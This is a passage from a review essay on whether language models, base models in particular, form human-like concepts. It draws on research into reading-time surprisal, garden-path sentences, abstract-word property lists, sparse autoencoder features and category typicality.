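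Wentworth's favourite example, a container of gas, is awkward for his hypothesis. The entropy of a gas depends on how many arrangements of its molecules count as the same overall state. The equations of motion do not determine which arrangements to count together. Physicists choose which differences to ignore, and an observer with much finer instruments could choose differently. A defender could reasonably answer that almost any observer of ordinary size, with ordinary instruments, would ignore the same differences. But this makes the concepts natural for a certain kind of observer, which is a weaker claim than the hypothesis.

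The essay expects only some concepts to diverge. Once a system can reliably recognise dogs, there may be no better way to do it than by the features people use, so its concept of a dog should stay familiar as the system improves. Theoretical concepts are more likely to change. People have replaced most of their physics since the ancient Greeks but hardly changed their idea of a dog, and a system more capable than people would presumably keep replacing the physics. (Yudkowsky uses electrons as an example of a shared concept, while the essay's argument would put them among the concepts likely to be replaced, though he may have a less advanced system in mind.) The essay also describes concepts that people invent for a particular purpose. Nobody needs the concept of a pawn before chess exists, and a system with tasks of its own will need concepts that people have never had a use for.

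A base model's task is to predict text, so concepts of its own should mostly concern text. For example, it might distinguish far more finely than any reader does between passages that are about to end and passages that are not, or between lists with a fixed number of items and open-ended ones.

For base models, however, this argument can support either side. If physics does not determine how a learner should divide things up, something else must, and for a base model the obvious candidate is its training text. People wrote most of that text using concepts they already had.

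### The reply from human text

A commenter under Wentworth's post uses this point against Yudkowsky. Human values may depend on human internals, but so does human behaviour, and anything that predicts human behaviour needs some way to represent what drives it. Treating people as pursuing goals takes little computation and is fairly accurate, so the commenter expects a good predictor of people to contain human values as more or less explicit variables. This should hold even for values that people express badly. Knowing what someone is trying to say makes it easier to predict their fumbling account of what they care about, just as knowing the correct answer to a mathematics problem makes it easier to predict students' mistakes.

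The reply is especially strong for base models. "Easy to understand" may be a reflective concept for a person, but for a base model it is a fact about its environment, which consists of text in which people call some things easy and others hard. To predict which word a textbook reviewer will choose, the model has to track what people find easy, whether or not anything is hard for the model itself. The Chicago essay mentions a stronger version of the idea, that learning a language already means learning the ontology built into it, and finds it partly correct.

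Predicting human judgments does not require sharing them, though. Another reader noted that someone who studied an extraterrestrial species for long enough could learn what it finds easy and what it considers ethical, without using any of the faculties people use to examine themselves. That person would know the aliens' categories but still sort the world by human ones. A base model might treat human concepts the same way, using them to predict the judgments of people in the text.

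The reply also assumes that human concepts are the most efficient means of predicting human text. The most efficient means may be different for a network with billions of parameters than for a brain. Such a network might do as well with thousands of partial rules that together match a human category in most cases but not in unusual ones. And the reply doesn't limit how many other concepts the model forms. So there are good reasons to expect a base model to contain human concepts, but much weaker reasons to expect it to rely mainly on them.

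### Surprisal as a measure of human expectation

The best-measured difference between base models and people comes from research on reading. Surprisal theory, which the psycholinguists John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, holds that the effort of reading a word rises in proportion to its surprisal for the reader. Researchers can't observe a reader's probabilities directly, so they substitute a language model's, and fit an equation such as

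reading time = a + b × surprisal + effects of word length, frequency and position

where b is the number of milliseconds each bit adds. If the model expects what readers expect, its surprisals should predict where they slow down. The method suits base models well, as it needs only the probabilities that they compute anyway.

For some years, language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting how long people take to read it. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) reviews how that trend broke down. In 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported that, among recent base models, the larger ones predicted text better but reading times worse. They also found that the Pythia models' fit to reading times improved until the models had trained on about 2 billion words, then declined even as their text predictions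 kept improving. One cause was that stronger models assigned higher probabilities to rare words, especially nouns and adjectives, than weaker models did, and so underestimated how long people spend on them.

Oh and Tal Linzen have since proposed an explanation, which Lappin summarises in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026). They suggest that current models can link distant words more easily than readers can, because the models have near-perfect access to everything earlier in the passage, while a reader's memory of it fades. On this account, researchers who want to model human reading should make language models less superhuman. Michaelov and Levy cite earlier experiments that support this, in which shortening the context a model could use, or weighting it towards recent words, improved the model's fit to reading times.

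Lappin adds evidence from grammar. In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car", a reader has to remember "the man" across "near the cabinet" to know that "holds" is right. In early tests, models did worse than chance on such sentences. Andrew Lampinen later gave the Chinchilla models two example sentences before testing them, which he considered less help than people get from their instructions. The larger model then did better than people on nearly all the constructions he tried.

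### Reading times and simple word statistics

Michaelov and Levy propose instead that reading times mostly reflect very simple statistics. An n-gram model predicts a word from the n − 1 words before it, using only counts. A bigram model's prediction of "nest" after "its" depends on how often "nest" follows "its", and not on the rest of the sentence. They calculated n-gram surprisals from six large bodies of text and compared them with the eye movements of 470 people reading short passages. Word frequency and bigrams gave the highest correlations with reading times. The correlations got progressively weaker with longer n-grams, which use more context.

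They then tested base models from three families, most of them at many points in training, and added data from 14 people who had read an entire novel. For each version of a model, they calculated how closely its surprisals followed bigram surprisals and how closely they followed the length of time readers' eyes first rested on each word. Within each family these two figures correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, so the more a model's predictions resembled bigrams, the better they fitted human reading. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because many of the versions come from the same training runs and both figures rise early in training and fall later. Anything else that followed the same course would correlate with them too. But the results from raw counts, which involve no training, support the same conclusion.

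The timing of eye movements offers a plausible explanation for the pattern. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the brain needs more than 100 milliseconds of that time to prepare the movement. The N400, an electrical response that marks the brain's activation of a word's meaning, comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the eyes reach the word. Readers therefore often have to decide to move on while they are still working out the previous word, so the decision can hardly depend on a full understanding of the sentence.

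### Garden-path sentences

On some sentences the gap between models and readers is much wider. Most people who read "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm" first think the girl was feeding a lamb. They discover at "remained" that someone had fed lamb to the girl. Psycholinguists call this a garden-path sentence, and measure the effect by comparing it with an unambiguous version that begins "The girl who was fed the lamb". In an experiment by Huang and colleagues with 2,000 participants, people took over 300 milliseconds longer on "remained" and the next two words in the ambiguous version.

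Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026) report in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* that the ambiguity raises GPT-2's surprisal over those words by about 4 bits. On ordinary sentences, each bit adds about 2 milliseconds of reading time, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds. The actual delay in human readers is nearly 40 times as long. Either the model's expectations differ from people's, or the delay involves something other than surprisal, such as going back to reinterpret the sentence.

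Timkey and his co-authors tested whether the models track more interpretations at once than people can. They used networks that predict words together with an explicit grammatical analysis, which let them limit the number of analyses the network could track to anything from 1 to 1,000. These networks learn from sentences with their grammar marked, so they are not base models in the usual sense. With only two to ten analyses available, the predicted delays grew but were still far too small. The delay predicted at "remained" was still far too small even when the researchers removed every correct analysis, leaving the network with only the reading that misleads people.

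In *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) asked whether any network of this kind could produce surprisals high enough to explain the human delay. They trained GPT-2 further on garden-path sentences to bring the reading times calculated from its surprisals closer to real ones. A penalty kept the training from doing this just by changing the number of milliseconds of reading time per bit of surprisal. They tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words had not occurred in its training. The table gives the share of the human delay that the smallest GPT-2 captured at the word after "remained".

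| Ambiguous sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | 15% | 73% |

Training on one type of sentence also helped with the other two, and the new models predicted reading times on ordinary stories better than before. The method could not reproduce every effect. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", which most researchers attribute to memory rather than expectation. After the same kind of training on such pairs, the best model reproduced only 22 per cent of the difference.

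Yoshida and colleagues caution that surprisal theory may be impossible to refute if researchers are allowed to train a network on reading times until it fits them. For the question of concepts, the effect of that training on text prediction matters more. The small GPT-2's perplexity on one set of stories, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 53 to 80, or by about 0.6 bits per token. The network's predictions can be brought closer to a reader's expectations, but this makes it worse at predicting text, the task base models are trained on. Defenders of the second view are right, at least on this point, that predicting human text and matching human expectations are different goals.

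### More memory and knowledge, or different concepts

None of this shows that base models divide up the world differently. A person who remembered every word on the page and knew many rare words would also be a poor guide to how long ordinary readers take, but would still think that robins are birds. Greater knowledge explains well why models predict reading times poorly for rare nouns and adjectives, and greater memory explains why their predictions improve when researchers restrict the context. Garden-path sentences are harder to explain this way, as the experiment with limited analyses shows, but they concern grammar and the difficulty of correcting a mistake. A model could underestimate that difficulty whatever its concepts of the things the sentence describes.

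Reading times are a poor test of shared concepts. A table of bigram counts has no concept of a bird, yet its surprisals correlate with reading times almost as well as those of the best-fitting neural models. A good fit is therefore no evidence that a model shares our concepts, and a worse fit is little evidence that it has others. The N400 is a better test because it is more closely tied to the meaning of words. Michaelov and Levy note that recent work by Michaelov and Benjamin Bergen finds that stronger language models match people better on the N400 than weaker ones do.

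## The view that models represent human-like concepts but do not use them when they generate

Some researchers now doubt that a model has a single set of concepts that shapes everything it does. Both the claim that models inherit human concepts and the claim that they form their own rest on that assumption. A model's vectors might place "grief" near "loneliness" and far from "theory", as people would, while its text about grief mentions few of the feelings that people bring up. Whether the model shares the human concept of grief would then depend on the test. Researchers would find a match if they read the vectors or asked the model how emotional the word is, but not if they let the model write freely.

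Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert if researchers can read it out but the model does not use it. A model may also use a representation but give it less weight than people give the corresponding knowledge. Most of the evidence on human concepts concerns this milder possibility.

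### Listing what comes to mind

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) make the fullest case for this view in *The Grounding Gap*. Theories of grounded cognition hold that people understand abstract words, such as "justice", through experiences, feelings and social situations. The researchers examine whether language models connect these words to the same things.

Twenty-one models did a task from Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer's study of German abstract nouns, with 293 of the nouns translated into English. For each noun, the model had to give four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, as spontaneously as possible and without using synonyms. The prompt included one example, "sympathy", with the answers "hug", "friends", "joy" and "sun".

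Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then sorted the answers into categories. "Hug" is sensorimotor, because people can experience it through the senses. "Friends" is social, "joy" is an internal state, and "sun" is an association, because it is linked to sympathy by theme or symbol but doesn't describe it. A fifth category holds other abstract concepts that do describe the word. The researchers merged this category with the associations under the name "verbal association".

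In an invented example, a model answers "justice" with "courtroom", "law", "fairness" and "scales". A courtroom is visible, so it counts as sensorimotor. Law and fairness are abstract concepts and scales are a symbol, so all three count as verbal associations. Each model does the task ten times, giving 40 properties per word. If 8 of these are sensorimotor, 4 social, 2 internal states and 26 verbal associations, the model's profile for "justice" is 20, 10, 5 and 65 per cent.

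To compare models with people, the researchers took one category at a time and correlated the model's shares with the human shares across all the words. They then averaged the four correlations. Here is how that works for internal states, with four words and two imaginary models:

| Word | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| justice | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| courage | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| theory | 10% | 5% | 20% |
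| grief | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Correlation with people | | 1.00 | 0.38 |

Model A mentions internal states half as often as people do, but its correlation is perfect because it mentions them for the right words. Model B mentions them as often as people on average but for the wrong words, so its correlation is low. A shortage of emotional properties and a low correlation are therefore separate findings, and the real models showed both.

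All 21 models gave more verbal associations and fewer internal states than people did. Their overall shares of sensorimotor and social properties were closer to people's. The best average correlation with people was 0.37, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. Larger models were no better. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, also reached 0.37, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. The leading models' profiles correlated much more with one another than with people's, although the models come from different companies.

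A second experiment, with 236 abstract words from a study by Kelly and colleagues, gave a similar result. Chlapanis and colleagues report a best correlation of 0.33 in their main text and 0.36 in an appendix, against a human ceiling of 0.91. The instructions in this experiment were to give five clues that would help a partner guess the word, and not to list whatever came to mind. The gap also appears when models describe a word deliberately, so free association cannot fully explain it.

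The same experiment included 119 concrete words. The models did better on these, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.53, but the human ceiling is above 0.9 for concrete words too. A substantial gap therefore remains for ordinary objects, although the researchers conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

### Rating the same kinds of content

The models did much better when the researchers named the content of interest. Troche, Crutch and Reilly had asked people to rate 751 English nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, emotion, morality and time. For emotion, people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with "I relate this word with human emotion." The models received the same instructions. Ratings from the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings.

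The paper gives the human ceiling as 0.89 in its main text and 0.78 in an appendix. By the lower figure, the best models rate words about as well as the data allow. Even the weakest, Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.59 on the group of dimensions that includes emotion and morality. Size made little difference on those dimensions. Larger models rated sensory content much better than smaller ones did, but not movement. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five assistants with 20 people on ten dimensions and also found that larger models came closer to human ratings, but not on every dimension.

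Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recognise emotional, social and sensory content when asked about it, but do not retrieve it as people do. If so, the information should be present inside a model while it produces a list. The team used sparse autoencoders to look for it in two instruction-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B.

To find features related to each kind of content, the researchers first chose 426 nouns that scored highly on published norms for sensorimotor, emotional, social or abstract content. Another model wrote ten sentences ending in each noun, such as one about a surprise party that ends in "surprise". The researchers removed the last word and recorded which features were active just before the model being studied would have to supply it. A feature became a candidate if it was typically active for at least five nouns of one kind.

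They then gave the models prompts asking for properties of Troche's nouns and measured each candidate feature at the end of the prompt, just before the list would begin. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the human ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but with 751 nouns, the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach only about 0.15 by chance.

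The features do not match their labels exactly. One of the best sensory features the paper describes responds mainly to food. Still, some sensory features tracked human ratings better than the model's own ratings did, so a model can contain information that its answers do not reflect.

Finally, the researchers held one feature at a time at a high value while Gemma 3 4B listed properties. Social properties rose by 14.7 per cent, internal states by 9.4 per cent and sensorimotor properties by about 5 per cent, so the features can influence what the model lists. The researchers treat this only as a check on their labels, since forcing a feature high does not show what it does normally. To test that, they would have to switch the features off and see whether the emotional properties disappeared. If they did, the model would be using the features, but less than people use the corresponding knowledge.

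### How strong the contrast is

All 21 models are either closed commercial assistants or open instruction-tuned models, so the results don't show how base models behave. Post-training could have produced part of the gap, because developers train assistants to give informative answers. An assistant that treats a request for properties of justice as a request to explain justice will mention law before anger. Researchers could test a base model by giving it several human lists followed by a new word, then measuring the probability it assigns to the properties people named.

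Random variation in the models' answers explains little of the gap. Chlapanis and colleagues ran Gemma 3 4B 100 times, and its correlation with people rose from 0.309 with ten runs to 0.322 with all 100. This implies that two sets of ten runs would correlate with each other at about 0.9. The same model scores 0.27 in their main ranking, so the figure evidently varies by a few hundredths for other reasons, but the distance to 0.97 is much larger.

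The ceiling needs more care, because it compares one panel of people with another, and averaging removes individual quirks. The standard formula for the correlation R between two panels of n people is

R = n r / (1 + (n − 1) r)

where r is the correlation between two single people. The clue experiment had about 30 people per word and a ceiling of 0.91, which makes r about 0.25. One person's clues would then correlate with the panel's average at √(r × R), or about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is lower, even though its profile contains 50 clues per word and the person's only five. Models do differ from people here, but a typical person would also be a long way from 0.91.

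Sorting the properties into categories introduces some error too. The automatic coder agreed with an expert's labels 67 per cent of the time in the first experiment, whereas the two human coders in the German study had agreed 77 per cent of the time. When a person relabelled the answers of three leading models, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, so the choice of coder hardly matters within the new study. But the German team had labelled the human lists years earlier and may have defined the categories differently. The words were also in German for the human participants and in English for the models. The ceiling doesn't account for either difference. A stricter test would use the same automatic coder to label human lists in English.

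The models may also have seen the published ratings in training. Troche's norms came out in 2017, and *Machine individuality* (2026) uses a database of norms that appears to include them. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) found signs that models had memorised well-known psychological questionnaires, larger models more than smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues do not report checking for memorisation. It would fit the finding that sensory ratings improved with model size, but it fits the ratings of emotional and social content less well, because small models did nearly as well on those as large ones.

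The two tasks also use different words. Troche's nouns range from concrete to abstract, and a high correlation is easier to get on a list with both "lemon" and "theory" than on one with only abstract nouns. The study also doesn't show how closely people's own ratings predict their own lists. If someone rates "justice" as highly emotional but lists courts and laws, people also have a gap between rating and listing. The case that models have concepts they don't use would be much stronger if the same people and models had rated and described the same words.

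### One model, three tasks

An earlier study, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), did give people and models several tasks on the same words. It used three tasks to estimate the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. People listed features and judged which things had them, chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, and rated the similarity of pairs from 1 to 7. The feature data came from Dutch speakers in Belgium, and the data for the other two tasks came from English speakers in the United States.

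The three maps of the concepts made from people's feature lists, choices and ratings agreed well. The feature lists accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in the map from the choices and 84 per cent in the map from the ratings. The maps from the choices and the ratings shared 72 per cent of their variation. GPT-3's maps from feature lists and choices also shared 72 per cent, but its map from ratings shared less than half with either. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable conceptual core, whereas a language model recomputes the meaning of each word from its context and may have no such core.

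The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the researchers tested GPT-3 and the FLAN models, which are all post-trained and far weaker than current systems. GPT-3 failed mainly at rating pairs with a number, which may have been because it used the scale poorly. Its feature lists explained 89 per cent of the variation in the human feature lists. Asking models to reason before answering brought them closer to people, but made only some models more consistent across tasks. The 30 items came from two very different groups, tools and reptiles, so the scores also depend heavily on whether a map separates the two.

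*Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) still cites the finding as a basic difference between people and models, but does not repeat the experiment. Results from other tasks are mixed, so inconsistency between tasks is not a general property of language models. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) asked models and people which aspects of a situation distinguish one emotion from another, then compared their answers with their earlier ratings of the emotions. The models were more consistent than the people. Different models also agreed with one another more than random groups of people did on all 15 emotions.

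*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) compares the behavior of eight instruction-tuned models with their internal representations. Each model was given 5,000 nouns in two tasks. In forced choice, it saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. In free association, it wrote five words that it associated with the noun. The researchers then used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare how similar the nouns were in each task with how similar the model's vectors for them were.

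The similarities from forced choice matched the vectors much better than those from free association, as one would expect if free generation made less use of the model's representations. But Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the data. Forced choice pairs every noun with every other, while free association can yield any word, so two related nouns may share few answers. Sparse data can therefore make free responses look unrelated to a model's representations, though this explanation is harder to apply to the results of Chlapanis and colleagues, who sorted 40 properties into just four categories.

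### Structure that a model encodes and fails to use

Lepori and colleagues tested more directly whether a model uses what it encodes. They assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid, then produced a long sequence of words by moving at random between neighbouring squares. Earlier research had shown that as a model reads such a sequence, its vectors for words on neighbouring squares gradually become more alike. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four instruction-tuned models. The models could not have learned the layout in training because it was arbitrary.

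In one test, the models only had to continue the sequence, and they reliably chose a word from a neighbouring square. They often failed when the sequence was part of a user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though their vectors reflected the grid at least as well as before. A few intervening tokens were enough to make this information hard to use.

In a harder test, the models had to infer a rule. After the sequence, they saw several pairs of words in which the second word was two squares below the first, and had to complete a new pair. They succeeded about 40 per cent of the time on the smaller grid and less often on the larger one. When the researchers included each word's coordinates in the prompt, some models exceeded 75 per cent on the smaller grid, so those models could learn the rule. Part of the problem was that the words' vectors reflected the grid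 less clearly in the example pairs, where the models needed it, than they had in the sequence. GPT-5 and other reasoning models of 2025, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words lay along a line but failed almost completely on grids.

These are the clearest examples of structure that a model represents but does not use, but they concern layouts learned from one prompt, not concepts that appeared millions of times in training. They also show the opposite pattern from the results on abstract words. Lepori and colleagues' models used the grid when they continued the text but failed when they had to answer a request. Chlapanis and colleagues' models did well when they answered a specific question and badly when they listed freely. Base models continue text, so the grid experiment suggests that a base model may use its representations better than an assistant's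 answers would indicate.

### Reading probabilities or asking for an answer

Research on grammar has more systematically compared these two ways of testing a model. A researcher can check whether a model gives "Mary is sad" a higher probability than "Mary are sad", or ask it which sentence is better. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that direct questions underestimated models' knowledge. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) notes that in their study, the answers diverged further from the probabilities as the question became less like predicting the next word. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) adds that the order of the options can distort the answers, a problem Laubrock also had to allow for.

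Measuring probabilities has less of an advantage over prompting in larger models. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 instruction-tuned models on how emphasis changes a sentence's meaning. If Mary gave her teacher one book and nothing else, and also gave a book to a friend, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. Every model gave the right sentence the higher probability more often than chance. When asked to choose between the two sentences, small models did worse, but some larger ones did much better.

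Pasternak suggests that the larger models understand emphasis but seldom write emphasised words unprompted, so the probabilities they assign to such sentences are a poor guide to what they know. When he replaced capitals and italics with random symbols, which a model would be even less likely to write, accuracy fell for both the probabilities and the models' answers, but it fell more for the probabilities. He compares probabilities to producing language and answers to understanding it, and argues that neither is the only correct measure.

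The same could apply to abstract words. A model may represent the link between justice and anger but rarely mention anger when it lists the properties of justice, because such lists in its training text rarely mention it. On this explanation, the model's knowledge of what people write in lists outweighs the link with anger.

Higher accuracy on direct questions does not always show that a model has knowledge it fails to use when it generates. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models infer "not all" from "some", and reports that direct questions gave higher accuracy than the models' probabilities in nearly every case. But it measured accuracy as the share of "true" responses, so a model that tended to agree with any statement would also score well.

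*Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) has the best comparison of models' representations of concepts with their answers. It reports how often a model's vectors agreed with the majority of people on 2,539 questions about which of two words is closer in meaning to a third. Guessing would agree 50% of the time, and individual people agreed 82% of the time. The 17 base models agreed between 59% and 82% of the time, each at its best layer. One of the smallest, with 450 million parameters, reached the human level. The models also made consistent errors. For example, most people chose "meow" over "rat" as closer to "cat", but every base model chose "rat".

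Linhardt and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned versions the questions. Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters scored 0.80 when judged by its vectors and 0.44 when judged by its answers. With 7 billion parameters, both scores were 0.79. So the gap between what a model represents and what it answers can close as models get larger, at least for choices between two words. In the free lists of abstract properties, larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

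The tuned Qwen models' vectors matched people much better than the base models' vectors, which scored only 0.66 or 0.67. Judging a base model by its assistant's representations can thus overstate how human-like the base model is. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) compared 77 models in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* and also found that instruction-tuned models made more human-like similarity choices than base models. But they gave both kinds the same question, adding only "Answer:" for the base models, so some of the difference may come from how well each kind responds to a question.

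The strongest evidence that base models have knowledge they don't use is still Laubrock's finding that several of them represented whether a statement was true but gave answers that did not reflect it. That finding is about truth in question-answering, and nobody has shown that base models also fail to use concepts they represent when they write ordinary text.

### Where the three views disagree

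The views predict different structure within categories. If models learn human concepts from text, a base model's vectors should reproduce much of how people rank members of a category by typicality, with the robin ahead of the penguin among birds. If the model forms its own concepts, it may separate birds from tools but rank the birds differently than people do. If it represents human concepts without using them when it generates, its vectors should match people's rankings better than its writing does.

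Sensory concepts are harder to interpret because a model that describes colours or movements badly may represent the relevant information without using it, or may never have learned it from its training text. The sensory features in Gemma suggest that it represents at least some of this information.

The text that base models write is the most direct test of whether they use human concepts. If it mentions feelings, people and physical detail about as often as human text does, and in connection with the same things, then the shortage of these in the lists comes from post-training or from the task of listing. If base-model text has the same shortage, it probably comes from the original training.

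The views also differ on what further training would help. A model that represents human concepts but underuses them might only need to learn to use them more. Training on images, for example, may improve how a model uses knowledge of categories it already has. If the information is missing from text, the model would need another source, such as perception. If a model's concepts depend on the units it predicts, dividing text into different units could change those concepts.

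## Whether categories match in their internal structure

Shani and colleagues found that models sort words into human categories much better than they rank the members of each category by how typical they are. They also argue that models compress information more efficiently than people do, and lose some of the detail that makes human categories useful. The sorting result is fairly solid, but the results on ranking and compression depend heavily on how the researchers turned vectors into scores.

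### Sorting words into categories

The human ratings come from two studies by Rosch, with 48 and 552 items, and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, with 449. Judging by their names, most of the next-token predictors that Shani and colleagues tested are base models. The clearest exceptions are five models that DeepSeek trained further for reasoning.

Shani and colleagues took two kinds of vector for each item. The static vector comes from the model's input layer and is the same wherever the word occurs. The contextual vectors come from the later layers, after the model has processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." For words with several tokens, they averaged the tokens' vectors.

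They grouped the vectors with a program called k-means, which starts from a chosen number of centres, K. The program assigns each item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its items, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The researchers then scored the groups by their adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the human categories:

AMI = (MI − expected MI) / (maximum MI − expected MI)

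Mutual information (MI) is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster provides about its human category. The expected MI is the average MI for random clusters of the same sizes.

The average AMI was about 0.45 for static vectors and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60. In English, larger models did no better than small ones. When the researchers translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models did better. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of training text in those languages.

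The figure for static vectors is doubtful. An appendix table gives BERT-large static scores of only 0.16 to 0.27, depending on the data set, and Llama 3.1 70B scores below 0.04. The same table contains negative values for a related measure that cannot be negative, so at least part of it is wrong. The best-layer scores are more trustworthy because they hardly changed when the researchers restarted the clustering from different random centres.

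Shani and colleagues also followed the categories through training in OLMo-7B, using 57 of the model's published intermediate versions, from about 4 billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly. Meanwhile, the layer with the highest AMI shifted from layer 29 to layer 23.

### Ranking the members of a category

Shani and colleagues measured typicality with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, such as those for "robin" and "bird". It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers applied it to the static vectors and, separately, to the layer that had given the best AMI. The table shows some of the rank correlations with people's ratings for the two larger data sets.

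| Model | Static, 552 items | Static, 449 items | Best-AMI layer, 552 items | Best-AMI layer, 449 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.35 | 0.44 | – | – |
| BERT-large | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.04 | −0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Word2Vec is an older program that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it, so it has no later layers. It did better than every base model in the study on both of these data sets. Even simple co-occurrences in text therefore contain a fair amount of information about typicality, and noise in the ratings can't be the only reason the larger models scored low.

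These results could still be due to the method. Static vectors are only the input to a large model, which does most of its processing in later layers. Shani and colleagues report results for only one of those layers, the one that best separated the categories. A layer that places all birds close together may be the wrong place to look for differences among birds, and they note that it generally did worse on typicality than the static vectors.

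They also seem to have calculated one correlation over all the items in a data set, rather than one for each category. Their tables mark correlations as statistically significant from about 0.08 for the 552 items and 0.09 for the 449, which are the thresholds for a single correlation over that many items. Combining categories can hide a good match. Suppose people give three birds typicality ratings of 7, 5 and 3, and give three tools the same ratings. A model's similarities to the category name are .60, .55 and .50 for the birds and .30, .25 and .20 for the tools. The model ranks the items within each category exactly as people do, but the rank correlation over all six is only 0.48, because the birds are all more similar to their category name than the tools are to theirs.

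In the appendix captions, similarity is measured to the centre of the model's own cluster instead of to the category's name, and higher human scores mean less typical items. Agreement with people would then give negative correlations, so the captions are presumably mistaken.

### Reading typicality from sentences

Cosine similarity to a category's name is one of several ways to look for typicality in a model. It treats all the numbers in the vectors alike, although many of them may encode a word's grammar, frequency or formality. Another way is to use a base model's probabilities, which reflect whatever the model uses to predict the next word.

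Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2021), in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?*, used Rosch's ratings of 565 items to test small models without post-training, including GPT-2 and BERT. They compared, for example, the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" with its probability after "A penguin is a". Because they scored only the category word, a model could not do well just by giving low probabilities to rare words such as "emu".

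The correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.24 to 0.41. Even the lowest is well above the scores in the table for GPT-2 medium, which was tested on nearly the same ratings. But a model that only counted sequences of up to five words did about as well as some of the small neural networks, so part of the match comes from stock phrases. All the models distinguished typical from atypical items less sharply than people do.

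A second test drew on the psychological finding that people are more willing to conclude that all birds have an unfamiliar property after learning that robins have it than after learning that penguins do. Misra and colleagues gave the models sentences with invented words, such as "Robins can dax", and measured the probability of "All birds can dax" as the next sentence. Because models tend to repeat a phrase they have just read, whatever the category, the researchers also measured the probability of a sentence about an unrelated category and of the original conclusion after a scrambled first sentence. They then removed the variation that these two measures explained. The remaining scores correlated with typicality at 0.27 to 0.45. An invented property can't appear in a memorised phrase about robins, so this is better evidence that the models' predictions depend on typicality.

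In 2021, Misra and colleagues reasonably concluded from small models that text alone is not enough to acquire human-like knowledge of typicality, though the larger models generally did better in their first test. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) tested later models in Italian, including Llama 3.1 70B, which did best. For each category, the researchers put the examples that people name most and least readily into sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" and checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. Llama was almost 20 per cent more accurate when the two examples differed a lot in how readily people named them than when they differed little. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to the categories' internal structure. However, the test scores the whole sentence, so a model could succeed partly because the examples people name first are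 also common words.

Models match people more closely on some related judgments when asked directly. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) studied statements about whole categories, such as "birds fly". Models rated how likely a member of a category is to have a feature, and how likely something with the feature is to belong to the category. On Rosch's theory, both likelihoods help determine typicality, since a typical bird has the features that most birds have and few other things do. Across 64 statements, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.38 to 0.85 for the first question and 0.34 to 0.77 for the second. Because these ratings are answers to questions, they are weak evidence about base models. They also concern the features of categories more than the ranking of their members.

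For base models, the best evidence of structure within categories is still that Xu and colleagues could predict human ratings, such as the speed of different animals, from Llama 3 70B's representations. The same model has some of the lowest best-layer scores in the table above. The two results are not directly comparable, because Xu and colleagues predicted ratings of properties such as speed, not typicality, and used full descriptions, while Shani and colleagues used single words. Even so, the model's representations probably do contain differences within categories, but with little effect on the angle between "robin" and "bird".

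### Whether encoders have more human-like categories
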